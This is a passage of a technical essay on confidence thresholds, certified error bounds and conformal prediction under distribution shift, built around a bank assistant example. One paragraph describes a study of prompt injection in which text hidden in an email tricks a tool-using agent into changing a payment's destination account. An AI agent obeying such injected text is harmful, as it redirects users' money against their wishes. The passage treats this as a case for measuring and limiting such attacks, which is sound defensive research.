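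*Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026), an opinion piece in PLOS Biology, cites earlier work on a network trained on over 3 million camera-trap images of wildlife from 18 studies in the United States. The network was about 97% accurate on data like its training data, but its accuracy fell to as low as about 36% on other datasets from the same region. These figures measure only accuracy, so they don't show how many of the errors would have passed a confidence threshold.

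The Polish news site Geekweek goes a little further in *Złudzenie inteligencji. Modele AI nie radzą sobie w prawdziwym świecie*, quoting Murray as saying that a wildlife model can work badly yet seem very sure of its conclusions. That is plausible, but the article gives no confidence measurements to support it. It cites a comparison on six medical imaging datasets in which better performance on out-of-distribution images didn't bring better detection of errors on familiar ones, so a score that is good at one of these tasks may be poor at the other.

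*CLOSER* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what a threshold does when the data change. A simulated robot searches a building for an object, such as a bed, and stops when it classifies something as that object. Stopping ends the search, so a wrong stop can't be undone. Before the robot stops, a vision-language model checks the candidate and answers yes or no. If the probability of its answer is below a threshold, the robot defers the decision and can look again. The researchers chose the threshold on HM3D, a collection of building scans, and kept it fixed on new scenes.

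They compared it with their own method, CLOSER, which trains the model to answer "uncertain" when the view is too poor to decide. In the table, a false stop means accepting an object that isn't the target. The deferral columns cover only poor views, where deferring was the correct choice.

| Where the objects came from | Poor views deferred, threshold | Poor views deferred, CLOSER | False stops, threshold | False stops, CLOSER |
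|---|---|---|---|---|
| New HM3D scenes | 81.4% | 84.6% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Another collection, MP3D | 63.7% | 82.1% | 17.9% | 8.6% |
| Computer-rendered hard cases | 46.8% | 79.2% | 23.4% | 9.8% |

The threshold also made the robot reject a larger share of real targets in the rendered cases (20.7%) than in new HM3D scenes (11.2%). The policy was therefore accepting more wrong targets and rejecting more real ones, while deferring less often when it should have.

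The false-stop rate is the share of all the wrong objects the robot considers that it accepts, so it differs from accepted error, which is the share of stops that are wrong. Suppose the policy accepts 80% of real targets and 12.6% of wrong objects. If the robot meets equal numbers of both, about 14% of its stops are wrong. If it meets three wrong objects for every real target, about 32% are. Accepted error can therefore rise in a new building just because it contains more sofas that look like beds, even if the model is no more likely to accept each one.

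CLOSER has some advantages in this comparison. A rule based on the object's size, visibility and distance determines which views count as poor, and CLOSER learned its "uncertain" answers from the same rule. It also combines up to four views of an object. With only the latest view, its false-stop rate in HM3D was 11.4%, close to the threshold's 12.6%. The more important result is that CLOSER's rates changed little between collections, while the threshold's changed a lot.

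Lookalikes caused errors even when the data did not come from a new collection. In HM3D, the object detector on its own accepted 79.2% of the sofas it had mistaken for beds. A yes-or-no check reduced this to 53.1%, and CLOSER reduced it to 35.4%. As with the freeze request, the hardest cases closely resembled something on the list.

### Language models can answer too much or too little

Language models can decline a question in words, without a threshold. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 models do this on 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises or outdated information. Larger models did little better. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models worse at declining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which developers explicitly train reasoning models on.

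These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figure may not hold for current ones. The benchmark also measures whether models decline in words, not how often they make confident errors. But each failure to decline adds an error that the threshold must stop. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but fail to express this by declining. A confidence score that used this internal information might do better than the model's own words.

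A threshold can also fail by accepting too few answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) took a threshold set on MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions, and applied it to ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The transferred threshold accepted 28.8% of one model's answers, compared with 69.5% for a threshold set on ARC itself. For Qwen and Gemma models, it accepted none. If this happened at the bank, the assistant would make no confident errors, but the staff would have to read every request.

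Acceptance was also zero between NQ Open and TriviaQA, two sets of open-ended factual questions. The paper attributes this to differences in confidence scores and error rates between the datasets. But acceptance stayed at zero under every strategy tested, no matter how many examples from the new dataset were used, so the move between datasets may not be the only cause.

As with the satellite encoders, a good result on matching data was a poor guide to choosing a confidence method in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026). The paper calibrated reasoning models on mathematics questions in some languages and tested them in others. Its method had an average calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. A variant that used token probabilities did well when the calibration and test data matched, but it was worse than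 the main method under every kind of shift in the study. When the type of mathematics question changed, the variant was also worse than the uncorrected token probabilities.

### Some thresholds kept working

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, found that a threshold could still provide useful control after the dataset changed. Their method splits a long answer into single claims, prompts the model for its confidence in each, and replaces claims below the threshold with vaguer ones, such as a year of birth instead of an exact date. If no version reaches the threshold, the method drops the claim.

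To choose the threshold, they take a set of example claims and find, for each one, the lowest threshold at which the method would turn it into a correct statement. A claim that was already correct needs a threshold of zero. They then choose a threshold high enough for most of the claims. With 100 claims and a target error of 10%, this is the 91st lowest of the 100 thresholds.

The researchers set thresholds on LongFact, which asks open-ended questions in 38 subject areas, and used them on FActScore, which asks for biographies. Averaged over five models, the error on FActScore stayed broadly in line with the targets, especially when the target was low, though control was worse than on LongFact. FActScore also seems to have been harder for these models, so the result probably isn't just due to easier questions. The average could still hide failures, because one model's error could be above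 the target while another's was below it.

*CARE* (2026) reports similar success with thresholds meant to limit omissions in medical summaries. The omission rate stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 transfers between datasets and reached 15.5% in the other. The thresholds had kept the rate well below the limit in the original datasets, which left room for it to rise after transfer. But the transferred thresholds were inefficient, and the paper still recommends recalibrating for a new domain.

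*SIEVES* (2026) tests a threshold after both the data and the answering model change. Its method uses a small model to score the visual evidence for an answer to a question about an image. The researchers chose a threshold on 3,695 answers from a model called Pixel-Reasoner, then applied it unchanged to OpenAI's o3's answers on five datasets. SIEVES had a higher average utility than the competing selector at four of five penalty settings. The paper concludes that its scores transfer in many settings, but it doesn't claim that the threshold controls the error rate on new data.

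### What might explain the difference

Explanations of why some thresholds transfer and others don't are still largely conjecture. The studies use different models, tasks and confidence scores, so comparing them can suggest an explanation but can't confirm it.

The simplest explanation is slack between the error limit and the error measured in testing. If the bank's limit is 20% and its threshold gives an accepted error of 8% in testing, the error can more than double before the bank exceeds its limit. *CARE* gives this reason for its own results. It could also explain why Goren and colleagues had more success with low targets, though they didn't test that. A bank can create more slack by raising its threshold, but it then defers more requests, and confident errors like the one on the freeze request may still get through.

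Whether the new data are easier or harder probably matters too. A threshold chosen on hard questions may be needlessly strict on easy ones, which would fit the move from MMLU-Pro to ARC, while one chosen on clear images may be too lenient on damaged ones, where the same confidence goes with more errors. Difficulty can't be the full explanation, because the LongFact thresholds worked tolerably well on a dataset that seems to have been harder. It may have helped that the model was still judging individual factual claims there, or that it could fall back on vaguer claims that were more likely to be true.

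Perhaps the most important factor is whether confidence falls when the input becomes less informative. The satellite study allows a fairer comparison because all its encoders were tested on the same images. Encoders whose confidence changed less when the representation changed tended to make confident errors more often on strongly altered images, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Part of this correlation comes from how the errors are counted, since an error counts only if the representation changed a lot and confidence stayed high.

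One encoder, Panopticon, also doesn't fit the simpler pattern in which representations that barely move produce many confident errors. Its representation changed little under damage, but its share of these errors was 3%, the lowest of all. Lehmann and colleagues suggest this might be because it was trained on images from many kinds of sensor, but they couldn't test this with only one such encoder.

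## Why does a good in-distribution result not certify the threshold elsewhere?

Since some thresholds transfer and others don't, the bank might want a statistical guarantee. The strongest one it can get from in-distribution data is a certificate that accepted error is below its target. The certificate is mathematically sound, but it applies only to the population that supplied the calibration examples.

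### Building a certificate

The bank first freezes the model, the confidence score and the threshold, so none of them can change in response to the calibration labels. It then runs the policy on the calibration set and counts the accepted requests, $n$, and the errors among them, $k$. The accepted error in the whole population, $R$, is unknown.

If the calibration requests are independent draws from that population, each accepted one is wrong with probability $R$. In a proof, *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) classifies each calibration request as deferred, accepted and right, or accepted and wrong. Given the number of accepted requests, $n$, the number of errors among them therefore has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $R$.

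The Clopper-Pearson upper bound, which dates from 1934, is the error rate $U$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would have a probability of only $\delta$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} U^j (1-U)^{n-j} = \delta$$

The bound is too low only if the calibration set happens to contain unusually few errors, which has a probability of at most $\delta$. With no errors at all, the sum has a single term, so $(1-U)^n = \delta$ and

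$$U = 1 - \delta^{1/n}$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, 58 accepted requests without an error give a bound of 5.03%, and 59 give 4.95%. The bank therefore needs at least 59 error-free accepted requests to certify an accepted error of 5% with 95% confidence. If the true accepted error were 5%, the chance of 59 correct answers in a row would be $0.95^{59}$, or about 4.85%, just below $\delta$. With one error, the bank needs 93 accepted requests, and with two it needs 124.

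This calculation covers one threshold chosen in advance. If the bank tries 20 thresholds and keeps the one with the best result, it has 20 chances to be misled by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. Each bound then fails with probability at most 0.25%, so the chance that any of the 20 fails is at most 5%. The minimum number of error-free accepted requests rises from 59 to 117.

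In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) simulated choosing a threshold solely because its measured error on 200 calibration examples was below 5%. Error on a large test set from the same population exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were.

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied certificates of this kind to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Their algorithm sorts the calibration examples by confidence and runs a binary search for the threshold that accepts as many as possible within the target error rate. With 5,000 examples, the search tries 13 thresholds, so each bound uses a failure probability of $\delta/13$. On CIFAR-10, with a 1% target and an overall failure probability of 0.1%, the chosen threshold accepted 78.6% of test images with an error of 0.92%.

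The search picks each threshold after seeing the errors at the previous one, but the published proof sketch assumes every threshold is fixed. The bank can avoid this problem by listing all the candidates before looking at any labels, although it then has to correct for the whole list.

### A certificate in full

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) follows the stricter procedure. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 92.9% test accuracy, then compared five confidence scores. He used separate data to fix 21 candidate thresholds for each score, and planned to test them with 250, 500 and 1,000 calibration images. That makes 315 rules, so each is allowed a failure probability of 0.05/315, or about 0.00016.

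When the score was the highest class probability, the selected threshold accepted 845 of the 1,000 calibration images, and the model misclassified 15 of them. The measured error was 1.8%, and the corrected bound was 4.04%, within the 5% target. Without the correction, the bound would have been about 2.7%. On the 10,000 test images, the threshold accepted 8,480, and the model misclassified 175 of them, an error rate of 2.06%.

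Both the bound and the test result look comfortable, but the 95% describes how often the procedure goes wrong over all possible calibration sets, including those for which it certifies nothing. If a procedure rarely issues a certificate, most of the ones it does issue can be wrong. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) simulated a case with 78 calibration examples and a demanding target, where the procedure issued a certificate only 0.4% of the time and 69% of those certificates were wrong. The errors were mostly small, typically 4% to 12% above the target in relative terms, so a 5% target would become 5.2% to 5.6%. This is a minor concern for a bank with thousands of labelled requests and a target it can easily meet.

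### The step that needs the same population

The calculation bounds $R$, the accepted error in the population that produced the calibration set. To apply this bound to next month's requests, the bank must also assume that they come from the same population. This assumption is easy to miss in Geifman and El-Yaniv's theorem because $P$ denotes both the source of the calibration sample and the population on which the theorem defines accepted error.

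Gogulapati states the premise and makes no claim about shifted data. The name ShiftGuard reflects the project's original aim. His code can corrupt images, but he ran no tests on corrupted images, and all his results come from one dataset and one training run. He also notes that he can't verify the premise even for clean images, because the calibration images came from CIFAR-10's training collection and the test images from its official test set.

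More elaborate certificates have the same limit. The certificate in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) also guarantees a minimum acceptance rate, so a policy can't pass by deferring nearly everything. Yu and Liu too assume independent draws from one population and claim no robustness to shift.

To isolate the effect of the premise, Zhou and Wang applied the same certified rules to the same data, split in two ways. They simulated six groups of inputs that differed in error rate and in how well the score separated errors from correct answers. In one split, all six groups appeared in both the calibration and test data. In the other, three groups supplied the calibration data and the other three the test data. They allowed a failure probability of 10%. The table shows how often test error exceeded the target with the Clopper-Pearson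 bound.

| Target accepted error | Same groups in both | New groups in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 11% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% |
| 20% | 1% | 30% |

These groups were artificial and differed a lot. With a real detector of AI-generated images, tested on images from three generators missing from the calibration set, the rate at a 20% target rose only from 0% to 6%, still within the allowance. But that was an average, and the result depended on which generators the test included. In a further set of 100 runs, the target always held when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators, and always failed when it included all three.

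Balaji found a similar pattern with language models. He set thresholds on school mathematics problems and applied them to other benchmarks. The error rate on accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of 45 cases where the new problems were harder, and in none of the 27 where they were easier. A threshold certified on one task can therefore meet its error target on another, but the calibration data don't show whether the next task will be harder.

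### A small share of outside requests can be enough

To calculate the effect on the bank, let $p$ be the share of requests that are out-of-domain. Suppose the policy accepts a fraction $a$ of the in-domain requests, with accepted error $r$, and a fraction $b$ of the out-of-domain requests, with accepted error $s$.

Of all requests, $(1-p)a$ are in-domain and accepted, and $pb$ are out-of-domain and accepted. The wrong ones among these make up $(1-p)ar$ and $pbs$, so accepted error in use is

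$$E = \frac{(1-p)\,a\,r + p\,b\,s}{(1-p)\,a + p\,b}$$

Suppose the policy accepts 80% of in-domain requests and gets 2% of those wrong, about as in Gogulapati's test. Suppose also that all out-of-domain requests belong to unknown classes, like the freeze request. The policy accepts only 40% of them, but every one it accepts is wrong. Here is what happens to 1,000 requests.

| Out-of-domain share | In-domain accepted | Of these, wrong | Out-of-domain accepted, all wrong | Acceptance rate | Accepted error |
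|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800 | 16 | 0 | 80% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 760 | 15.2 | 20 | 78% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 720 | 14.4 | 40 | 76% | 7.2% |

At a 5% share, the out-of-domain requests already cause more than half of the errors. Accepted error passes 5% once their share reaches about 6%. The policy defers out-of-domain requests more often than ordinary ones, so the confidence score helps somewhat, but not enough. The bank would see little change in its workload, since the acceptance rate falls by only four percentage points as accepted error more than triples.

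The in-distribution test estimates $a$ and $r$ but gives no information about $p$, $b$ or $s$. If a tenth of requests are out-of-domain and have no right answer on the list, the same test result is consistent with an accepted error anywhere from 2%, if the policy defers all of those requests, to 14%, if it accepts them all. To narrow the range, the bank needs labelled out-of-domain requests, from which it can estimate $b$ and $s$ separately.

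### Two worlds with the same records

No test can extract $s$ from the calibration data without further assumptions. For example, the bank could handle a temporary freeze in two ways. It could use the lost-card procedure, which would make "lost card" the right answer to the freeze request, or it could have a separate procedure for freezes, which would make "lost card" wrong. No customer in the calibration set asked for a freeze, so the calibration requests and their labels would be the same in both cases.

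More generally, suppose two labelling rules, $g$ and $g'$, agree on every request the calibration population can produce and disagree on every request in some new population. A prediction on a request from the new population can match at most one rule. The policy's accepted errors on that population under the two rules therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

Suppose a test of the frozen policy can certify that accepted error on the new requests is below 5%. Its input looks the same in both worlds, so it issues the certificate equally often in both. The certificate is false in at least one of them. If the test's probability of issuing a false certificate is at most 5%, it can therefore issue the certificate at most 5% of the time in either world. It could do the same by ignoring the data and issuing the certificate at random 5% of the time.

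Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove theorems about learning based on this idea. A learner gets labelled examples from one population and unlabelled examples from another, and has to predict well on the second. One construction places the first population on the odd multiples of a tiny number along a line, all labelled 0, and the second on the even multiples. Any stretch of the line contains almost the same share of each population, so they look alike, but they share no points. The even points could be all 1 or all 0. For any learner and any sample size, one of these labellings gives an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

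Both labellings count as covariate shift, because no input occurs in both populations and so no input's right answer changes between them. The bank might reasonably say that its phone customers mean the same things as its typing customers, but that alone wouldn't certify the threshold for phone customers. Unlabelled phone transcripts wouldn't help here either, since they would be identical under both labellings.

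One might object that real populations overlap. Overlap helps, but it doesn't always remove the difficulty. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that even under very strong assumptions the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives one version of the result. Every input is at least half as common in the first population as in the second, and the learner knows a small class of rules that contains a perfect one for the second. There are still cases where it needs at least

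$$\sqrt{\bigl(1 - 2(\varepsilon + \delta)\bigr)\,|X|}$$

examples, counting labelled and unlabelled ones together, where $|X|$ is the number of possible inputs, $\varepsilon$ the allowed error and $\delta$ the allowed failure probability. With both set at 5% and a trillion possible messages, this comes to about 894,000 examples.

These theorems are about learning a good classifier, while the bank only wants to check the one it has. But if a test could identify classifiers that do well on a new population without using labels from it, one could learn a good classifier by running the test on many candidates until one passed.

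Such results describe the worst case, and many models do work well on data unlike their training data. In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) assume that some way of summarising the inputs makes the old and new data comparable, and study what data are needed to find it. In the easiest cases, the original labelled data rule out all the wrong summaries. In others, unlabelled examples from the new population are enough, because a wrong summary puts them far from everything in the original data. In the hardest cases, two summaries fit both the original labelled data and the new unlabelled examples, so choosing between them requires labels from the new population.

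The shortcut from the bank's records is of the hardest kind. "Mentions my card and wants something done" and "has lost the card" give the same answers on every past request. They differ on the freeze request, and you can't tell from its text alone how the bank handles freezes. If the bank can rule out one of the two from what it knows about its products, the assurance comes from that knowledge, not from the calibration test.

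### More data, a higher threshold or a stricter target

If the bank labelled ten times as many past requests, the gap between the measured error and the certified bound would narrow, but the extra requests would come from the same population. Even if the bank knew that $r$ was exactly 2%, accepted error in the example would still be 7.2% at a 10% out-of-domain share. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, make the same point about systems that learn by imitating an expert: if the new situations never occur in training, even infinite labelled training data can't determine what the expert would do in them.

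More calibration data from the original distribution can increase the number of confident errors, because a tighter bound allows a lower threshold to qualify. In Gogulapati's experiment, going from 250 to 1,000 calibration images raised the share of test images accepted from 70.8% to 84.8% at the same 5% target. If many out-of-domain inputs have confidence scores between the old threshold and the new one, the policy starts accepting them. By contrast, labelled requests from the new phone line would change the population that the certificate covers.

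Raising the threshold can reduce the number of out-of-domain requests accepted, but its effect on accepted error depends on how quickly it removes them compared with in-domain requests. Suppose the bank raises the threshold until both acceptance rates halve, to 40% in-domain and 20% out-of-domain, and in-domain errors disappear. At a 10% out-of-domain share, accepted error is still 5.3%, and staff have to read 62% of all requests instead of 24%. If the accepted out-of-domain requests have confidence near 1, as the theorem about ReLU networks allows, the higher threshold might remove none of them. The policy would then accept 40% of both kinds, and accepted error would rise to 10%.

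Zhou and Wang tried a cautious version of this remedy, in which they calculated a separate threshold for each calibration group and used the strictest one. At a 10% target, this cut the share of trials that exceeded the target from 27% to 1%, but the acceptance rate fell from 62% to 2%. The method still has no guarantee for a group harder than any in the calibration set.

The third option is to certify 1% in the hope of staying below 5% in use. This creates slack but requires at least 299 error-free accepted examples instead of 59. The stricter target also still applies to $r$, and accepted error can exceed 5% even when $r$ is zero, as in the example above. How much slack the bank needs depends on $p$, $b$ and $s$, which it hasn't measured.

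There's also a limit to what any threshold can do when the model itself gets worse. If a model's overall error is $\mu$ and the target is $\alpha$, the best possible policy defers only wrong predictions. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives from this that any policy meeting the target must defer at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of its inputs. At a 10% target, that is 15.6% when the overall error is 24%, and 35.6% when it is 42%. Suppose the bank's model went from the first error rate to the second on new requests while the policy still deferred 20% of them. Even if every deferred prediction were wrong, at least 27.5% of the accepted ones would be wrong too.

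## Which coverage guarantees stop holding when future data differ?

The bank's assistant could return several candidate intents for an uncertain request and let a member of staff pick one, instead of deferring the request. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, guarantees that such a set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, called set coverage. The guarantee holds for any model, however inaccurate, but only if the new requests resemble the calibration requests. When they don't, coverage can drop sharply, and on some real datasets it has fallen from above 90% to below 25%.

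### Building the set

Split conformal prediction, the simplest version to run, needs a trained model and a calibration set that was not used in training. The bank gives each calibration request a score that is high when the model did badly on it, such as one minus the probability the model gave the right intent. The ten example requests from the start can serve as the calibration set. The seven that the assistant got right have scores between 0.01 and 0.45. Suppose the model gave the right intent a probability of 0.41 for the phone bill, 0.30 for Tom's money and 0.06 for the electricity, so their scores are 0.59, 0.70 and 0.94.

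With $n$ calibration examples and an allowed miss rate of $\alpha$, the bank sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 80% coverage, $11 \times 0.8 = 8.8$ rounds up to 9, and the ninth smallest score is 0.70. For a new request, the set then includes every intent with a score of at most 0.70, which means a probability of at least 0.30. If "card problem, please help" gets 0.50 for "lost card" and 0.35 for "balance", the set contains both.

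A higher coverage target makes the sets larger. For 90% coverage, the bank takes the tenth score, so each set includes every intent with a probability of at least 0.06. For 95%, it would need an eleventh score, but there are only ten, so every set has to contain all four intents.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that the ten calibration requests and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. If we assume for simplicity that no two scores are equal, then the new request's score, computed for its correct intent, is equally likely to have any rank among the eleven, from lowest to highest.

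If it is among the nine lowest, at most eight calibration scores lie below it. It is therefore no higher than the ninth calibration score, and the set contains the right intent. If it is tenth or eleventh, at least nine calibration scores lie below it and the set misses. Coverage is therefore 9/11, or 81.8%. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) writes out the same rank argument for the general case:

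$$P(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})) = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

Here $C(X_{n+1})$ is the set for the new request and $Y_{n+1}$ is the correct answer. Ties can only increase coverage. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by less than $1/(n+1)$, so a large calibration set gives almost exactly the level the bank asked for. The proof doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, so a poor model gets the same coverage as a good one, but with larger sets.

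The probability is an average over both possible calibration sets and new requests. With only ten calibration requests, about 38% of the calibration sets the bank might collect would give coverage below 80%. The certificates for accepted error instead limit how often an unlucky calibration set leads to a false claim.

### Bounding a loss instead of a miss

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method from misses to other losses, such as the share of a tumour's pixels that a model fails to mark. The user has a setting $\lambda$ that makes the system more cautious as it increases. Each calibration example has a loss $L_i(\lambda)$, which is never above some maximum $B$ and never rises as $\lambda$ increases. The method picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

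$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The added $B$ is the worst possible loss, used in place of the new example's unknown loss. If the user knew the real loss and picked $\lambda$ using all $n+1$ losses, the expected loss on the new example would be at most $\alpha$, because that example is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$. Assuming the worst loss can only make $\lambda$ more cautious, so the limit still holds. With a loss of 1 for a set that misses and 0 otherwise, this procedure is split conformal prediction.

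For an acceptance policy, the loss can be 1 when the policy accepts a wrong prediction and 0 otherwise. With 999 calibration requests and a 2% target, the bank may lower its threshold as long as it accepts at most 19 errors. But this limits accepted errors as a share of all requests, including deferred ones. Chen and Li (2026) used the method in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* to decide which answers to mathematics problems a language model should submit. On one benchmark, with a 6.5% target, the model submitted wrong answers to 5.8% of the problems and right answers to 16.6%, so about a quarter of its submitted answers were wrong.

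The bank can't simply replace the loss with accepted error, because raising the threshold can increase accepted error, as in the ten-request example. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if losses can increase as the threshold rises, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to $B$, whatever the target.

### What an average can hide

Both guarantees are averages over all inputs, so they allow very poor results in part of the population even when nothing has shifted. Suppose that 5% of requests, in calibration and in use, ask for something that isn't on the bank's list. No set can contain the right answer to these, so the method treats their scores as infinitely high. That pushes the cutoff up until the other 95% of requests have a coverage of 94.7%. Overall coverage is

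$$0.95 \times 0.947 + 0.05 \times 0 \approx 0.90$$

The bank meets its 90% target, yet every customer in the 5% gets a set without the right answer.

If a group makes up a share $p$ of the inputs and the overall miss rate is $\alpha$, the group's miss rate can be as high as $\alpha/p$, or 100% if that is lower. The same limit applies to accepted requests. Suppose the overall miss rate is 10% and the bank acts automatically whenever the set contains a single intent, which happens for 60% of requests. If all the misses are among these requests, 10/60, or 16.7%, of the automatic actions are wrong. If only 20% of sets contain a single intent, up to half of the automatic actions could be wrong.

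*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a limit on the overall error rate can miss errors concentrated in one group of cases. It studies language-model agents that act through tool calls, which are structured commands such as a payment with fields for the account, amount and message. Text hidden in an email can trick the agent into changing the account number. The paper calls a field violated if untrusted text changed it against the user's wishes. Destination fields, such as a recipient or account, made up about 12% of all fields. A 1% limit on violations across all fields could therefore allow violations in about 8% of destination fields if they all fell there. In one test with a 10% overall limit, the system let through violations in 2.9% of fields, including every destination field that an attacker had targeted.

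One remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each role a field can have. Statisticians call this Mondrian calibration, and it gives each role its own coverage guarantee if the role has enough examples and its calibration and future data are exchangeable.

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests separate cutoffs for different patient groups when predicting death in intensive care. Patients were grouped by whether the hospital had recorded a particular measurement. With one cutoff for everyone, coverage in the worst group missed the 90% target by an average of 2.9 to 8.3 percentage points, depending on the dataset and model. Calibrating a separate cutoff for each group reduced the gap in all six combinations of dataset and model, by a median of 1.9 points.

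But when the researchers evaluated hospitals separately in the larger dataset, the improvement shrank for all three models and became a loss for one. The pooled figures looked better partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, 95% coverage at one hospital and 85% at another average to 90%. Separate calibration also can't correct for a group whose patients differ from one hospital to the next.

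### What each kind of shift breaks

The rank argument fails when the new request's score is more likely to take some positions among the calibration scores than others. The effect on coverage depends on what has changed in the data.

Under covariate shift, the mix of requests changes, which can raise or lower coverage. Suppose coverage is 95% on short requests and 70% on long ones. With 80% short requests, overall coverage is 90%. If the bank opens its phone line and 80% of requests become long, overall coverage falls to 75%. A shift towards short requests would have raised it. Because the relation between request and answer is unchanged, giving some calibration examples more weight can in principle repair the guarantee.

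Label-prior shift changes how much each intent counts toward overall coverage. Suppose the prediction sets contain the right intent for 60% of lost-card requests and 91.6% of the others. Overall coverage is 90% when lost cards make up 5% of requests, but it drops to 79% if a rise in pickpocketing increases that share to 40%. Coverage within each intent stays the same, so a bank that had calibrated each intent separately would have kept its guarantee.

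Under conditional-outcome shift, the correct label for an input can change while its prediction set stays the same, so the set may no longer contain the correct label. When the bank moves standing orders to the bills team, the correct label for "cancel my monthly payment to the landlord" becomes "bill", but the assistant still returns "transfer". If coverage was 90% for all types of request, and such requests make up a tenth of the total and never have "bill" in their sets, overall coverage falls to 81%.

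Coverage is zero for unknown-class inputs, because even a set of all four intents leaves out the right answer. If the calibration data contained no such requests and they later make up 5% of the total, coverage falls from 90% to 85.5%. In the earlier example, the total stayed at 90% only because the calibration data already contained them. If "none of these" is a permitted answer, a set can be right, but only when the model gives that answer enough probability. For the freeze request, the model gives "lost card" a probability of 0.97, so with a cutoff of 0.30 the set contains only "lost card".

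### How far coverage can fall

A general limit on the damage comes from the total variation distance between two populations $P$ and $Q$, the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event:

$$d_{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

Suppose the calibration requests come from $P$ and the new ones from $Q$. For a fixed cutoff, "the set contains the right answer" is one event, so its probability can differ between $P$ and $Q$ by at most this distance. Under $P$, its average probability over all calibration sets is at least $1-\alpha$. Under $Q$, therefore,

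$$P(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})) \ge 1 - \alpha - d_{TV}(P, Q)$$

If 5% of the new requests belong to unknown classes and the rest are unchanged, the distance is 0.05. The bound then guarantees at least 85% coverage, close to the true 85.5%. The bound is much looser for the wave of lost cards, where the distance is 0.35 if the other intents keep their relative proportions. It guarantees only 55% coverage in that case, while the true coverage is 79%.

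Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general result that doesn't require the calibration examples to come from one population. Let $Z$ be the whole sequence of $n$ calibration examples followed by the new one, and let $Z^i$ be the same sequence with the new example and the $i$-th one swapped. Then coverage is at least

$$1 - \alpha - \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{TV}(Z, Z^i)$$

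If the data are exchangeable, a swap doesn't change the distribution, so every distance is zero and the ordinary guarantee holds. If the examples are independent, each term is at most twice the distance between the population that produced example $i$ and the one that produced the new example. Suppose the bank calibrates on equal numbers of requests from each of the past twelve months, and the distance from today's requests is 0.01 for last month, 0.02 for the month before, and so on. The average distance is 0.065, so coverage falls by at most twice that, or 13 percentage points. When all the calibration data come from one population, the simpler bound is tighter because it lacks the factor of two.

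Either way, the bound is often too loose to help the bank. The distance includes every difference between the populations, even those that don't matter. If nearly all phone transcripts contain "um" and typed requests never do, the distance is close to 1 and the bound allows coverage to fall to zero, even if "um" has no effect on the assistant's output. Barber and colleagues reduce this problem by proving their result for distances between the scores, so a difference that doesn't affect the scores doesn't add to the distance.

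*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example in which the loss of coverage calculated from total variation tends to 2, or 200 percentage points. The paper replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest difference between the two populations in the share of scores below any one value. This distance leaves out events unrelated to a cutoff, and in the same example it gives a method with a valid 90% guarantee.

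The bank also doesn't know the distance in advance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating it impractical without the two populations' densities, the functions that give the probability of each input and answer together. The bound needs an upper limit on the distance, but unlabelled phone transcripts can provide only a lower limit, since the right answers may have changed too. With labelled phone requests the bank could estimate the distance, but it could also measure coverage directly and wouldn't need the bound.

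### Frozen thresholds on new tools

Rahman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their tool-call thresholds. If a threshold keeps the violation rate below $\alpha$ on one population, the rate on another is at most $\alpha$ plus the total variation distance between the two. They also froze the thresholds and measured the effect of changing the data.

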